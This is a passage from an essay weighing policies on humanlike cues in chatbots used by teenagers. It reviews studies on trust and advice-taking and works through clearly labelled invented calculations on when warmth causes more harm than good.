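*Faces of AI* (Kummer and Bick, 2025) describes an experiment that compares chatbots with more and fewer humanlike cues in simulated healthcare and retail settings, and measures whether people intend to follow the advice. Kummer and Bick predict that the cues will increase engagement when stakes are low but reduce trust when stakes are high. Their abstract describes work in progress and gives no results. If the prediction is right, people already become warier of a humanlike adviser when mistakes matter more, so there is less need for a rule that chatbots be less humanlike in those situations.

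In a University of Washington student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 American adults read about a woman called Anna who asks a chatbot about a security alert or about wearing a mask. The chatbot was either supportive or precise, and Anna's situation was either more or less risky. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place.

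The supportive style raised affective trust, the sense that the chatbot was caring and safe to confide in, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. This effect did not differ significantly between the riskier and less risky situations. In the less risky situations, both affective trust and trust in the chatbot's competence predicted whether people would follow the advice, but in the riskier ones only trust in its competence did.

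This fits the second view and suggests that warmth may matter least when stakes are high. But participants reported what they would do in someone else's place, and Su did not randomly assign how much they trusted the chatbot. The supportive replies were much longer than the precise ones and asked several questions, yet participants barely rated them as more supportive (p = 0.054). Anna was at university in the less risky situations and in her sixties or seventies in the riskier ones, so her age could explain part of the difference. All the advice was sensible, so the thesis can't show whether warmth makes dangerous advice harder to reject.

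Higher stakes don't seem to make people much more cautious in general, since the British adults in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following high-stakes and low-stakes advice about equally often.

### When following more advice does more harm than good

Even if humanlike cues do increase advice-taking, the effect could be good or bad. In the invented example of 100 pieces of advice, the plain chatbot is better than humanlike version A if a bad piece costs more than 3 times what a good piece gains. The general formula is:

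break-even ratio = extra good pieces followed / extra bad pieces followed

With version A, the ratio is always three-quarters of the number of good pieces of advice per bad piece. If following bad advice about a painkiller did 50 times as much harm as following good advice did good, version A would be better only if less than about 1.5% of the chatbot's advice were bad.

| Invented case | Extra good followed | Extra bad followed | Break-even ratio |
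|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, 20 bad pieces in 100 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Version A, 5 bad pieces in 100 | 14.25 | 1 | 14.25 |
| A tenth of version A's effect, 20 bad in 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Version B, 20 bad in 100 | 0 | 4 | Plain always better |
| Cues don't affect behaviour | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The third row shows that a weaker effect leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the choice of style matter less. If humanlike cues don't affect behaviour, that choice has to depend on other things, such as attachment or whether teenagers keep using the chatbot.

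A real experiment produced a pattern much like version A's. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 adults use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 76% of correct recommendations and 52% of faulty ones unchanged, compared with 61% and 39% in the other group. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. The questions hardly affected how well people distinguished correct recommendations from faulty ones (d′ was 0.66 with the questions and 0.56 without). If a teenager responded in the same way and 20 pieces of advice in 100 were bad, the break-even ratio would be about 4.6.

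Asking about someone's preferences is different from claiming to care about that person, and the questions also led to better-tailored recommendations. Still, the experiment shows that making a chatbot more attentive can lead people to follow more of both its good and bad advice.

Most chatbots handle both everyday and serious subjects. Suppose 90 of the 100 pieces of advice are about everyday matters and 10 are about serious ones. When the teenager follows advice, a good piece scores 1 point, a bad everyday piece scores −1 and a bad serious piece scores −50. The table shows the total score under different policies, using the rates at which the teenager follows advice from the plain chatbot and version A.

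| Invented policy | 20% of advice bad | 5% of advice bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain throughout | 8.8 | 54.7 |
| Humanlike throughout | −2.8 | 63.1 |
| Plain only on serious matters | 16.0 | 66.6 |
| The same, but 40% of serious matters go undetected | 8.5 | 65.2 |

In this example, improving the advice helps far more than changing the chatbot's style. A humanlike chatbot is worse than a plain one when 20% of the advice is bad but better when 5% is, so the best style also depends on the error rate.

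These totals depend heavily on assuming that good advice is worth no more on serious matters than on everyday ones. For a teenager who has taken an overdose, following advice to call an ambulance could do as much good as following bad advice would do harm. If good advice on serious matters were also worth 50 points, the humanlike chatbot would be better throughout, even if 20% of the advice were bad. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a plainer style. The case for one is strongest when bad advice could harm much more than good advice could help, as when a teenager asks about taking a drug for fun.

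Adding up points also lets many small benefits outweigh one disaster. Someone who thinks no number of good revision tips can make up for a death might prefer a plain style on serious matters, even if the totals favored a humanlike one.

### Fewer cues for all minors

A plain style for all minors doesn't require anyone to decide which conversations are serious. This is an advantage because harmful reliance can grow out of ordinary chats. *Tool or Companion?* argues that it can develop, sometimes unpredictably, even when someone starts by asking for technical support. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who came to depend on a chatbot for guidance after several conversations about a girl he liked. If trust built this way carries over to a question about medicines, switching to a plainer style at that point may come too late.

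The main objection to making chatbots less humanlike is that it gives up the benefits of warmth in every conversation to prevent harm in a few, and it may not prevent much. Adults entrusted no less money to a plain chatbot than to a humanlike one. Some teenagers might stop using a plain chatbot or move to one with fewer safeguards. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that simulated empathy can lead users to overestimate a chatbot's abilities, but also that users who notice a lack of empathy can feel less connected and secure.

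*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should adjust humanlike cues to a system's purpose and competence instead of treating them mainly as a danger. By this reasoning, a chatbot could be chatty about exam revision if it gives good advice on it, and plainer about drug interactions if it often gets them wrong.

### Fewer cues only when stakes rise

Making a chatbot less humanlike only for serious subjects keeps the benefits of warmth elsewhere. That is why this approach has the highest totals in the invented example when detection is perfect. The opinion piece in Undark proposes something similar. When a user mentions self-harm or shows escalating despair, the chatbot would tone down its content, stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support.

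The policy depends on recognising serious conversations, some of which look ordinary. A question about how many tablets are safe could come from a teenager with a headache or from one in danger. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review of 27 studies, lists chatbots' inability to detect nonverbal cues as a limitation in 17 of them and the absence of persistent memory in 15. Without such memory, a chatbot can't connect what a teenager wrote on Monday with Friday's question, and California's new law turns it off for minors by default. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may delay referring people with increasing depression and suicidality to human help.

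Suppose 20 in 1,000 conversations are serious, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest. It would miss 4 serious conversations, and 49 of the 65 sudden changes in style it triggered would happen in ordinary ones. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer serious conversations but would usually flag more ordinary ones.

Becoming less humanlike could also do harm when a chatbot has correctly detected a risk. A 15-year-old who has just admitted to self-harm might take a suddenly formal reply as rejection and decide not to mention it again. Some users of companion chatbots care a lot about continuity. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and punctuation back, and another said of a character changed by an update, "For me, the character was dead." *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* describes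 similar sadness among Replika users, who called it "Post-update Blues".

These users had lost a familiar personality after an update, which may hurt more than a change of tone for a few replies. They had also chosen companion chatbots, so they may have been more attached to them than most teenagers are to ChatGPT. Researchers would need to run an experiment to find out whether a change of tone mid-conversation makes people withdraw. They could start with adults and mild problems. Under a less abrupt version of the policy, the chatbot would keep acknowledging the user's feelings and drop only jokes, small talk and expressions of affection.

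### No claims of feeling or commitment

A chatbot that never claims feelings or promises a relationship has much less humanlike behavior to drop when a conversation becomes serious. The best evidence for designing chatbots this way comes from *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026), which randomly assigned 380 adults in China to one of two versions of a chatbot. Participants described a recent upsetting event and exchanged three messages with the chatbot. Both versions acknowledged their feelings. One then helped them look at the event differently and choose a way to cope. The other kept reassuring them, stressed that it would be available and encouraged them to come back for comfort.

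Both versions made people feel better by about the same amount, so promises of availability do not seem necessary for immediate comfort. But people who had received the reassurance felt more strongly that they would need the AI for such relief in future (by 1.01 points on a seven-point scale) and intended more strongly to rely on it (by 0.63). When they later faced another upsetting situation without AI, they recovered less and wrote slightly weaker coping plans.

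However, the two versions differed in more than their promises. The first taught people a way to cope, which may explain why they did better alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a designer only deleted "I'm always here". Neither version had instructions to claim consciousness, and participants did not discuss self-harm, abuse or a continuing crisis. Wang measured whether people intended to rely on the AI for comfort, not whether they followed bad advice.

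The main objection to making chatbots less humanlike when stakes are high is that it might make teenagers less attached to them without making them better at rejecting bad advice, especially if they follow a chatbot's advice mainly because it seems competent. It might also rule out phrases such as "I'm glad you told me", which may encourage a frightened teenager to keep talking.

### Better advice in the same voice

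The fourth policy keeps the chatbot's style but improves its accuracy, statements of doubt and referrals to people who can help. It has the major advantage of not depending on which view of deference is right. If a chatbot gives half as many wrong answers and users accept the same share of them, they accept half as many errors, whether they follow it because it seems caring or because it seems knowledgeable. Experiments on statements of doubt and on sources also provide better evidence than most research on humanlike cues because they measured the answers people gave, although the participants were adults.

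However, teenagers may check less as errors become rarer. Doubt helps only if the chatbot expresses it about answers that are likely to be wrong, and too much doubt may drive people away. In the medical experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the tool in future (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5). Referral also fails when a teenager refuses to talk to anyone else.

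Training language models to be warmer also made them less accurate, so companies may be unable to improve accuracy without changing the chatbot's style. A company that kept a warm voice would have to test the warm model itself, using questions from distressed users.
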